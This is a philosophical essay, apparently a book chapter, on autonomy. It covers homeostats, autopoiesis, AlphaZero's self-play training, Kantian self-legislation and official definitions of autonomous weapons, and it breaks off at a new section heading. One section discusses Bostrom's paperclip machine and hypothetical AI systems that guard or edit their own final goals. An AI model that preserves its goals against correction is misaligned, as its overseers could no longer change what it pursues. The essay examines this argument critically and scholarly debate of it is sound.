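One of Ashby's examples of ultrastability in nature was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature that lives in a tube. The biologist Herbert Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains into the water around one. It bent to one side, and when the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the current that carries food to its mouth. Then it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. After many contractions, it broke loose and swam away to make a new tube.

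Ashby thought *Stentor*'s behavior closely resembled a homeostat stepping through its positions. The match is imperfect because he defined trial and error as a series in which each attempt is merely different from the last, whereas *Stentor* usually begins with responses that disrupt it little and moves on to ones that disrupt it more. Contracting stops it feeding, and leaving means abandoning its tube.

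A more important difference is what happens when the two systems fail. If the homeostat never finds a stable combination, its switches keep clicking and it suffers no damage. Someone can unplug it, store it for a year and expect it to work afterwards. When a cell stops working, it soon begins to fall apart, because its parts wear out and nothing else makes replacements.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used this property, which they called autopoiesis (from the Greek for self-making), to define living things. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes producing components that in turn regenerate the network. These components also make the system a unit distinct from its surroundings.

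Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how this works in a free-living cell:

1. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes and the fats assemble into membranes, which they can do only under the right chemical conditions.
3. The membranes, with proteins that carry substances across them, maintain those conditions by admitting nutrients and removing waste.

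Each step depends on the others. The membrane in step 3 comes from step 2, the proteins in step 2 come from step 1, and metabolism needs folded proteins as enzymes.

Varela generalised the idea beyond chemistry as organisational closure. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later stated it in terms of constraints. A constraint limits what a process can do, as a pipe limits where water can flow. In a cell, enzymes and membranes are constraints. A system has closure when each of its constraints is produced partly by other constraints in the system and helps to produce at least one other. A cell has closure but still needs a constant supply of energy and material from outside.

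The homeostat's magnets influence one another in a closed loop, but they do not make its coils or switches. A candle flame comes closer to self-maintenance, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But Jaeger puts flames and hurricanes a step below organisms, because they do not build a set of constraints that produce one another. Mossio and Bich (2014) consider such closure "highly unlikely" outside biology, and say it is controversial whether systems such as flames determine themselves in some simpler way.

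### How self-maintenance gives a system goals

A system with closure has something to lose if it is also precarious, meaning that it ceases to exist if its activity stops. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson, whom Tomczyk quotes, call a network precarious when each of its processes will stop or run down without the support of the others. The system must therefore keep taking in energy and matter to make up for the decay of its parts. This definition needs to be qualified because frozen embryos and bacterial spores can stop almost all activity and start again later. They survive because cold or dryness also slows their decay.

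On the self-maintenance account, a bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of glucose can have a goal without having a mind. Glucose is good for the bacterium in the sense that the processes that make it up would stop without a source of energy. If it swims the wrong way, it has made a mistake by a standard that follows from its own organisation, regardless of what an observer wants. A thermostat has no such standard, because a room at 12°C may be bad for the occupant but doesn't affect whether the thermostat continues to exist.

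This standard also separates actions from other movements that begin inside a body. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use the example of a person with Parkinson's disease. Her tremor starts within her body, but it is not something she does, because it results from a malfunction and does nothing to maintain her.

Di Paolo noticed that closure alone is too crude to guide behaviour, because a system either produces itself or does not, which leaves no room for better and worse. A system could produce itself and still do nothing about a threat until the threat destroyed it. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to respond to worsening conditions in time, which systems can have in different degrees. Ashby had similarly required, when he applied ultrastability to animals, that the changes begin before an essential variable reaches the limit of what the animal can survive. Bich (2024) likewise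 bases biological goals on regulation and the integration of an organism's parts as well as on closure.

One may still doubt that whatever keeps a system going is good for it. Oxygen keeps a candle burning, yet it would be odd to call oxygen good for the flame. A defender can answer that a system has goals only if it regulates the conditions of its own existence. A flame does not adjust its behaviour to keep its oxygen supply up, and a thermostat's existence does not depend on what it regulates. On this view, a bacterium's regulation of the conditions of its own existence is enough to define success and failure for it. The account does not establish that the bacterium's survival matters morally, and does not need to.

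### Robots with inverted vision

Di Paolo also tried to build some of this into a machine. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), he simulated robots that steered towards lights, each controlled by a small artificial neural network. Whenever a neuron's activity left a set range, its connections could change. He developed the networks by artificial evolution, which keeps the robots that score best and varies them over many generations. To score well, a robot had to approach a long series of lights while keeping its neurons within range.

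He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, a later paper that builds on this model, describes the swap as a minimal reproduction of a 1962 experiment in which a person learned to cope with spectacles that distorted vision. At first the robots could no longer find the lights, and in most cases their neurons went out of range, which set off changes in the connections. After a long period of poor performance, the robots approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

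The recovery is impressive because the robots had not practised with inverted vision. They work on the homeostat's principle, with two improvements. Each neuron changes only its own connections, so the robot does not have to search through settings for the whole network at once. The robot also has a task in an environment, whereas the homeostat only brought its magnets to rest.

The recovery still depended on a link between stable neurons and light-seeking that came from the experimenter. A neuron returns to its range whether or not the robot has reached a light, so a robot could in principle settle its neurons by sitting in the dark. The robots went back to the lights because evolution had selected those in which the two went together, and Di Paolo had chosen both standards. The robots also weren't precarious, because one that never found another light would get a low score but its neurons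 would not decay. So although the robot's light-seeking was robust, light was not good for it in the way glucose is good for a bacterium.

### Whether only living things have goals of their own

Jaeger concludes that no algorithm is an agent. He argues that a system has goals of its own only if it manufactures itself, because staying in existence is the one goal that nobody has to give it. An algorithm does not manufacture itself; people supply its instructions, data, objective and computer, so it always acts on behalf of someone else. Jaeger allows that a program may select among tasks without human intervention, and calls this a certain degree of autonomy. He applies the same reasoning to language models, whose task of completing text is very general but was still given to them from outside.

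He also wrote in 2023 that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems. The progress of language models since then counts against that claim, but not against the argument about goals, because a system might solve every problem people gave it and still have no goals of its own.

The argument is weaker if it relies on where a goal first came from. Jaeger accepts that an organism's well-adapted behaviour can result from natural selection, which took place before the individual existed. A bacterium did not choose to need glucose, so if that goal is its own, it must be because its present organisation depends on glucose. By the same reasoning, having a maker should not prevent a machine from having its own goals. A cell that chemists assembled from bottled ingredients would have its own goals as soon as it began to maintain itself. Jaeger comes close to accepting this when he predicts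 that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

Jaeger concedes that computer programs can imitate autopoiesis. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns that reproduce themselves on a simulated grid, and other researchers have written programs whose operations rewrite the programs' own rules. But Jaeger objects that engineers deliberately separate software from hardware. A cell makes the machinery that reads its genes by reading those same genes, whereas a computer program does not make the processor that runs it.

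Someone arguing that software can be autonomous could draw the boundary around the program and treat the processor as part of its environment. Closure concerns the constraints inside a system, so a program whose routines continually rebuilt one another might qualify. Organisms also use structures they did not make, as a hermit crab uses a snail's shell. The definition does not specify how much a system can depend on such structures before its closure becomes trivial.

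Precariousness is harder to achieve in a program. An ordinary computer's main memory loses its contents within a fraction of a second unless a circuit keeps rewriting them, so a running program does depend on something that decays. But the circuit refreshes the memory whatever the program does, and a copy on a disk can last for years. Programmers could bring a program closer to a cell by making its parts vanish unless its own activity renewed them. They would have written both the danger and the response, but the program's survival would still depend on what it did.

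Another reply is that self-maintenance need not involve the body. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether a habit can have an identity separate from the organism's. A habit fades if a person stops acting on it, so it has a kind of precariousness even though it has no metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, develop a related account in which error is a breakdown in the coordination of an agent's actions and goals. They apply it to a well-known mistake of infants, who keep reaching for a toy where they have repeatedly found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. The infant's survival is not at stake, but the reach is still an error by the standards of what the infant is doing. If this account is right, a robot with a sufficiently interdependent set of habits might have goals without being alive.

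### People with devices, and groups

Tomczyk tests how far the account extends by looking at systems that contain organisms but are not organisms themselves. One such system is a person and a device that continually affect each other, such as someone finding her way with equipment that turns images into touch. Tomczyk argues that the two together can form an autonomous agent, since the whole has a boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value. She admits that the person does most of this, because the device contributes to the activity but the value comes from its user.

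A group's norms may not belong to any one member. People in a queue, for example, follow a rule that they enforce together and that none of them could impose alone. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a social system consists of communications, not people, and that these communications produce further communications, which would give the system closure. John Mingers objects that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from the people who communicate. He also points out that a cell makes its own proteins, whereas a group does not produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once.

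Tomczyk concludes that a system need not be alive to be autonomous, but acknowledges that in both of her cases living parts are directly responsible for meeting the conditions. Her examples therefore show that something larger than an organism can be autonomous, but not that a system with no living parts can be, a possibility she leaves open.

They also cast doubt on the idea that closure lets a system fix its own boundary. When a mother cat carries her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten has not moved itself. But Fred Cummins observed that if the cat family is taken as the system, the movement comes from within and helps maintain it. A cell's membrane rules out many arbitrary boundaries, but self-maintaining systems may overlap, and an observer still has to say which one is acting.

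The gap between self-maintenance and self-government is widest in human beings. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and said the question was not easy to answer. If survival is the only standard, the soldier was. A hunger striker raises the same difficulty, since she deliberately lets her essential variables leave their limits for the sake of a principle. She clearly governs herself, though she maintains herself poorly. A bacterium keeps itself going but cannot consider whether to continue. Closure and precariousness can explain how a system without a mind comes to have a goal, but not how a system could examine that goal and give it up for another.

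## AlphaZero: finding the means to a goal set by others

In December 2017 researchers at the London company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. They gave it the rules of each game and defined success with a score for winning, and it worked out how to win. Ashby's homeostat had also found settings that nobody chose for it, to reach a goal set by its designer, but those settings only brought four magnets to rest. AlphaZero found a way of playing that was stronger than that of the best programs built on human expertise.

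### How AlphaZero learned

Earlier chess programs relied heavily on human knowledge of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Stockfish, which won a world championship for chess programs in 2016. Stockfish scored positions by features that people had designed, such as the value of each piece, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. It also used a book of opening moves and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero used no hand-designed features, opening book or endgame table.

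AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a board position, it calculates a probability, p, for each move and an estimate, v, of the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

During training, the search looked ahead by running 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to positions with high estimates, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The program then picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the simulations chose it. These probabilities, written π, are usually a better guide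 than the network's own because they reflect what might happen later in the game.

When the game ends, the rules give its result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the parameters, written θ, so as to reduce this quantity, in which the sum runs over the possible moves:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the estimate. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. With an estimate of −0.8, it would be 0.04. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the proportions from the search, and the third discourages extreme parameter values. Each adjustment tends to make the network better at guiding the search, and a better search produces better proportions for training the network. The opponent improves at the same rate because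 both sides use the same network.

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game and then played each copy against a leading program.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent over 100 games | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training |
| Result for AlphaZero | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

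AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with DeepMind using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. On one chip, nine hours of this training would have taken more than five years. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four chips. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it won by choosing better positions to examine.

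*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. Learning systems have since moved far beyond board games to include agents built on language models, which Chai and Railton (2025) discuss in *Agency in Humans and AI*. These agents write software, use tools and plan their own intermediate steps. AlphaZero remains a useful example because its goal is a single number, so the goal is easy to separate from what the program learned.

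### What it found and what people gave it

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people know about chess. During training it discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings and played them often. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could also detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although the network had never processed a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. Some of what it learned was new to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human ones. The researchers then had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions illustrating AlphaZero's concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them.

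Silver and colleagues also list what they supplied to the program. They matched the network to the board's grid and encoded special rules such as castling. They used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much random exploration to add, and they counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. Above all, they gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result.

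The rules described what can happen on a board, such as how a knight moves, and defined which final positions count as wins. A learner could in principle discover how a knight moves by trying moves and seeing which ones the game allows, but it could not discover in this way that winning is good. Without a score, the 44 million games would still contain checkmates of White and of Black, but nothing would make one better than the other for White.

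AlphaZero's learned parameters and its search therefore determine which moves it plays. It chooses them without relying on an operator or on its programmers' skill at chess, which it far exceeded. It still depends on its programmers for its goal.

### Autonomy as learning

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat a system as autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own experience instead of its designer's knowledge. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, they write that a rational agent should "learn what it can to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge". If a chess program cannot learn and its designers set the value of bishops too high, it will keep making bad exchanges until someone corrects that value.

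By this standard, AlphaZero is much more autonomous than Stockfish. Chai and Railton recount its developers' argument that its play improved as they removed human input. But the standard measures only where a system's knowledge comes from, so a program that learned entirely from experience how to carry out its owner's every wish would count as highly autonomous.

Russell and Norvig argued against letting an agent judge its own success, because it "could achieve perfect rationality simply by deluding itself" that it had performed perfectly. A version of AlphaZero that could redefine winning might call every position a win and never learn chess. The fixed reward is part of what makes its learning possible, since a system can learn from its errors only if it has some standard that does not change whenever it fails. This counts against the view that more autonomy always means fewer things held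 fixed.

Margaret Boden's three scales offer a broader measure of autonomy. In *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), she tried to reconcile two opposing intuitions. One is that a creature is less autonomous the more its surroundings determine what it does, like the ant described by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whose winding path results from simple reactions to obstacles. The other is that a robot following a plan somebody wrote in advance is a puppet. Boden reconciled them by treating autonomy as a matter of degree on each scale. AlphaZero does better on these scales than a robot vacuum cleaner, though unevenly.

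AlphaZero scores high for the influence of past experience, since it could choose different moves in the same position after one hour of training and after nine. However, it stops learning when training ends, so an opponent who then found a way to beat it could keep winning the same way.

AlphaZero only partly generated its own mechanisms. Nobody wrote its method of evaluating a position, but people designed the procedure that produced that method and decided which results to reinforce. Boden describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that randomly altered its own rules for making pictures. In each generation it displayed twenty pictures, and a person chose by taste which ones to breed from. AlphaZero's designers expressed their standard once, as a score, and the program applied it to millions of games without them. AlphaZero therefore has more operator independence than Sims's program, but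 people set the standard for both.

AlphaZero can also examine and change its own mechanisms in a rudimentary way, because the search corrects the network's first estimate and training then adjusts the network to match. But it always uses the same procedure, and always to improve its results in the game. Boden thought that a highly autonomous individual's mechanisms are "reflexively modifiable by wider concerns", which AlphaZero lacks. A human player, by contrast, might decide that her style is too cautious, or go easy on a child because she cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the result.

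### Would it play differently if the game changed?

Both accounts are about where a system's behaviour came from. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask instead what would happen if the consequences of the behaviour changed. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be the best possible object for blocking it, but the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit does qualify, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

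Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9. The mouse's two chances of getting the cheese swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change will start going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

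Kenton and colleagues can replace the mental word "aware" with an experiment. They let the mouse repeat the task many times under the new conditions and observe whether it settles on a different rule.

A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse responds both to changes in the ice and to changes in the location of the cheese. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. Changes in the ice then stop affecting its choice, which shows that it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. In chess, the same experiment would distinguish the goal of winning from the means of capturing the queen. If capturing queens no longer affected who won, further training would remove AlphaZero's tendency to capture them. This experiment can identify what a system pursues for its own sake without assuming that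 it has desires.

If DeepMind had reversed the reward, so that a player scored +1 for being checkmated, training would have produced a program that tried to force its opponent to checkmate it. Because the training process adapts to the reward in this way, it counts as an agent. The finished network doesn't adapt, because its parameters no longer change, so it doesn't count as one. It would keep favouring moves that win at ordinary chess, even though they score badly under the reversed reward. Kenton and colleagues also conclude that in reinforcement learning generally, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces usually is not.

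AlphaZero also allows an intermediate answer, because the finished program includes a search that uses the rules to score any simulated game that reaches its end. If somebody edited those rules so that stalemate counted as a win for the player who caused it, the search could find a stalemate one move away and choose it. In positions far from the end, AlphaZero would still rely on estimates that the network had learned from ordinary chess. The network alone does not adapt to the new rule, the network with its search adapts slightly, and the training process adapts fully. The answer therefore depends on which of these one treats as the system, as it did for the thermostat.

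Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thermostats. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. By this reasoning, the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. This seems too broad, since any sensibly designed chair together with its carpenter would also be an agent. The two cases also differ in a way that matters for autonomy, because people do all of the adapting in the thermostat's creation process, whereas a training run adapts by itself once somebody has set the reward. That is a good reason to say that AlphaZero, together with its training, governs its choice of means in a way that a thermostat does not.

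*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives another formal account, which leaves out how a machine was created. It looks for a consistent way to interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden situation. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of choosing actions in such a situation.) This approach is suitable when there is no record of how the machine came about. But it is very permissive, because even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

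The better approach depends on what one wants to know. Someone about to play AlphaZero under new rules should look at the finished program, while someone who wants to explain why its moves are so well suited to winning has to look at the training. In newer systems, the finished program and its training are becoming harder to separate. Chai and Railton describe "test-time training", which lets an agent adapt its reasoning while it carries out a task, so its policy is never quite finished.

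### Kant's self-legislation

AlphaZero may not govern itself, however well it adapts its means, because people chose its goal. This objection usually draws on Kant's account of autonomy, though that account requires something different from choosing one's own goals.

Kant distinguishes two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies to a person only if she wants a certain thing, as in "to win the game, protect your king", while a categorical imperative applies whatever she wants. If someone acts on a principle only because of something she desires, Kant calls her will heteronomous, even if nobody else gave her the desire. The object she desires then determines the law she acts on, and she uses reason only to work out how to get it.

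In the *Groundwork*, Kant asks what law a free will could follow instead. He argues that a free will must follow some law, because a will is a kind of cause and causes work according to laws. If that law came from outside, the will would not be free, so the will must give the law to itself. This law cannot get its content from any desired object, which leaves only the form of a law, namely that it holds for everyone. Kant concludes that one should act only on a maxim (the principle behind one's action) that one could at the same time will to be a universal law.

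His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could not get his loan that way. He cannot will that his maxim be a universal law, because his plan works only as long as other people do not act on the same maxim. A person who rejects the maxim for this reason is obeying a law that her own reason has made. Kant imagines a community in which every member makes the laws in this way and is also subject to them.

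In Kant's terms AlphaZero is heteronomous, since everything it has learned has the form "to win, play this". For Kant, autonomy depends on an agent's grounds for adopting a principle, so the ability to change its goal would not make AlphaZero autonomous. A program that gave up winning to play beautiful games would only have replaced one goal with another. A will that gives itself its own law has no reason to keep changing it.

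Hooker and Kim adapt this account to machines. They start from the idea that an action can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its causes, since we don't suppose that mosquitoes deliberate. The same is true of a hiccup, but holding one's breath to stop it is an action. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and Hooker and Kim argue that ethical principles are simply conditions for coherence. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically.

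Their central condition is that an agent must be able to suppose, consistently with its reasons, that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails this test, because nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them. The people who told the police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding, however, pass it. Their purpose was to avoid giving the family away, and they would have achieved it even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

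The test works only if the machine states its real reason. In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on routine journeys to save time. If all ambulances did this, drivers would ignore the sirens and the ambulances would save no time. A programmer could hide the problem by writing hundreds of narrow rules, each for one route at one time of day. Each rule would apply too rarely to change how drivers behave. Hooker and Kim therefore require the machine to produce and test the general reason behind the rules. They add that a neural network's output causes behaviour but is not a reason for it. AlphaZero plays a move because it selected that move often in its simulations. A commentator may explain that the move traps a bishop, but AlphaZero does not give that reason and cannot check whether it is a good one.

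Hooker and Kim's conclusion that unethical behaviour is not action is hard to accept. "He lied because he wanted her money" explains a lie, whether or not everyone could act on the same reason. If the lie were not the man's action, it would also be hard to blame him for it. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar objection to Kant in the nineteenth century, arguing that if people are free only when they act morally, nobody does wrong freely. Hooker and Kim make a good case that a machine able to give and test its reasons would be more self-governing than one that could not. But they do not rule out a machine that understands the test and still acts on a reason that fails it.

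### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

In debates about AI, people often interpret self-legislation more loosely, as the power to decide one's own goal or principle. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this "full autonomy" and opposes a widely held argument that no rational machine could have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are among those who make this argument.

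Their argument assumes that a rational agent has a final goal by which it judges every possible action. Changing the goal is itself an action, so the agent judges it by the goal it has now. For example, a more capable system like AlphaZero might be able to edit its own program and want only to win as many games as possible. If it considered an edit that would make it want draws instead, it would judge the edit to be bad, because it would win fewer games afterwards. It would then be content with draws, but that does not count in the edit's favour because the agent does not yet care about draws. Only a higher goal could justify the change, and by definition no goal is higher than the final one.

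AlphaZero never faces this choice, because its only actions are moves in a game and none of them alters its reward. The argument concerns more general systems. Bostrom illustrates it with a machine that starts with the goal of making paper clips, becomes vastly more intelligent than people and converts the whole universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering that goal. Advocates of the argument also find hope in it, because a machine that began with the goal of serving humanity would presumably keep that goal too.

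Totschnig first considers the objection that people change their deepest goals, so machines should be able to as well. Someone may give up a political cause she has devoted her life to and dedicate herself to her family instead. Defenders of the argument reply that she never had a truly final goal. They say evolution and society left her with a jumble of motives that prevail at different times, whereas engineers can give a machine a single well-defined goal. Totschnig thinks this reply is right about some people but not all.

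His second objection is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. A person who wanted to turn everything into office supplies would seem mad to us. Bostrom answers that this reaction reflects human sensibilities, which a machine need not share. Totschnig grants that this answer has some force, although it is hard to tell which features of intelligence are merely human when ours is the only kind we know well. In a blog post about the article, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that both sides share an assumption. Each objects that the other projects the wrong image onto future AI, but neither questions the aim of finding the right human self-image to project.

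Totschnig considers only his third objection decisive. The argument he opposes treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world, but an agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows. Suppose the paper-clip machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clips. Whether the bent wires it keeps making are still paper clips depends on whether a paper clip is defined by its shape or by its use, and the machine's view of this may change as it learns. Totschnig argues that an agent's understanding of the world also affects whether it regards a goal as valid.

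This objection is much stronger for some machines than for others. AlphaZero's goal does not depend on its understanding, because a fixed piece of code determines what counts as checkmate, however much the network learns about chess. No short piece of code defines a goal such as serving humanity, so a machine would have to rely on concepts it had learned. Even then, understanding a goal better does not always change it. A doctor who learns that bloodletting harms patients stops doing it because the goal is still the patients' health.

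Replying to Totschnig in the same journal, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) agrees in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that the argument for unchanging goals fails, but for a different reason. The argument assumes that an agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, which is impossible because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. A machine that avoided every action it expected to change its goal might therefore still change it by mistake. Real systems also have limited time and memory, so they may settle for an action that is good enough or avoid a risky one. Dennis thinks some might even deliberately alter their own goals.

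Her point about prediction is sound, but an accidental change of goal is not self-government. If a stroke turned a generous man into a miser, nobody would say he had given himself a new law. Deliberate changes are more relevant, but what standard would guide them? Totschnig's answer is values, which in Dennis's summary stand above goals and give them their authority. Dennis suggests how a programmer might build this. A machine could serve humanity at the highest level and make paper clips at a lower one, then switch to making something else once people had enough paper clips. But serving humanity would then be the machine's final goal, and that goal would still be fixed.

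Dennis doubts that an agent which flexibly takes up and drops projects for the good of humanity has only weak autonomy just because its highest goal never changes. Kant's account partly supports her, since it does not require a self-governing agent to keep revising its law. But it does require the agent to have its own grounds for accepting the law, and a fixed highest goal does not provide them.

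### Goals that nobody chose

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can set sub-goals and can have a minimal kind of agency. But she argues that their higher goals come from their designers, and so may belong to the designers and not to the systems. Her example is software that monitors a patient's mental health and might overestimate the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. The software's workings alone do not explain why overestimating makes sense. The explanation is that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, so responsibility for a mistake lies with them, and possibly with the medical staff who approved the software for that patient.

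Popa's case about responsibility is persuasive but, as with the bacterium's need for glucose, the origin of a goal is a weak test of whose goal it is. People did not choose hunger, fear or the need for company, so if having an unchosen goal ruled out self-government, no human being would be self-governing. Chai and Railton observe that the goals of current AI systems mostly come from people, but that nothing in the idea of agency requires this. People and other animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans, which helps them cope when circumstances change.

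Popa distinguishes organisms, whose goals arise from nature and nurture, from machines, whose goals serve a designer's purposes. But a person's goals can also serve someone else's purposes. Suppose a father decides before his daughter is born that she will be a chess champion, and trains her every day until winning matters to her more than anything else. He gave her the goal for his own purposes, much as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. One might well doubt that she governs herself at the age of ten, but it would be strange to conclude that she still cannot do so at thirty, whatever she has thought and done since.

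By thirty, she can ask whether chess is worth the life it requires. Her friends, her curiosity, her tired body and perhaps some resentment each give her a way to judge the goal her father chose. She may give up chess, or she may keep playing for reasons her father never had. Without these other motives she would have nothing to weigh against the wish to win, though defenders of unchanging goals regard such a mixture as bad programming. AlphaZero has only one number to maximize, so it has no other standard by which it could judge winning to be unimportant.

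Adding a second reward, such as one for beautiful play, would not be enough. If a fixed formula combined the two rewards, that formula would become the final goal, and AlphaZero could not question it either. Some formula, however complicated, may also describe how the daughter weighs her motives, but hers changes with what she learns, including about her father's plan.

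## Autonomous weapons: official definitions with and without a mind

A government that restricts autonomous weapons, or promises not to build them, has to specify which weapons it means. Most official definitions describe what a weapon can do without a person, but Britain's 2017 definition described what a weapon would have to understand.

The American Phalanx, a gun system that has defended warships at close range since 1980, is a good test of these definitions. It combines a rapid-firing gun, a radar and a computer. In automatic mode, the radar searches the sky, the computer works out from an object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does. A sailor switches the system on and can stop it, but a fast missile may leave too little time for anyone to approve each burst. The system has operator independence because its program and radar readings determine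 when it fires and at what, but it lacks self-government because the navy decided what it is for.

### Four definitions and one gun

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the 2012 version said "human operator". The change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. The definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

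The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous, although it steers itself. Missiles that find their target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how people use a missile. A loitering munition that circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar that starts transmitting is autonomous, because the operator chose only a type of target and the weapon selects the individual one.

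In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it was capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a suitable course of action on that basis. A system that responded to its sensors by following predefined rules was only automated. Under this definition, the gun is automated, and would be even if nobody on board could stop it, because it compares speeds and courses with stored criteria and has no grasp of why the captain wants the ship defended.

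In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates it, it strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description of what it should hit. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may not know them.

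The newest definition comes from a group of government experts working under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 they agreed by consensus to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. The engagement must also happen "in a way that results in loss of life". The definition probably covers a gun that shoots down missiles, even though nobody is aboard a missile, because the gun can also hit aircraft with people in them. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stated before the group adopted the text that a system's capability matters, not its purpose or primary function. In 1996 the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane that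 was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived.

| Definition | Close-in gun in automatic mode | Missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Pressure-triggered mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Outside the directive |
| Britain, 2017 | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
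| UN experts, 2026 | Probably autonomous | Not autonomous | Depends on the meaning of "identify" |

### Britain's promise about weapons that did not exist

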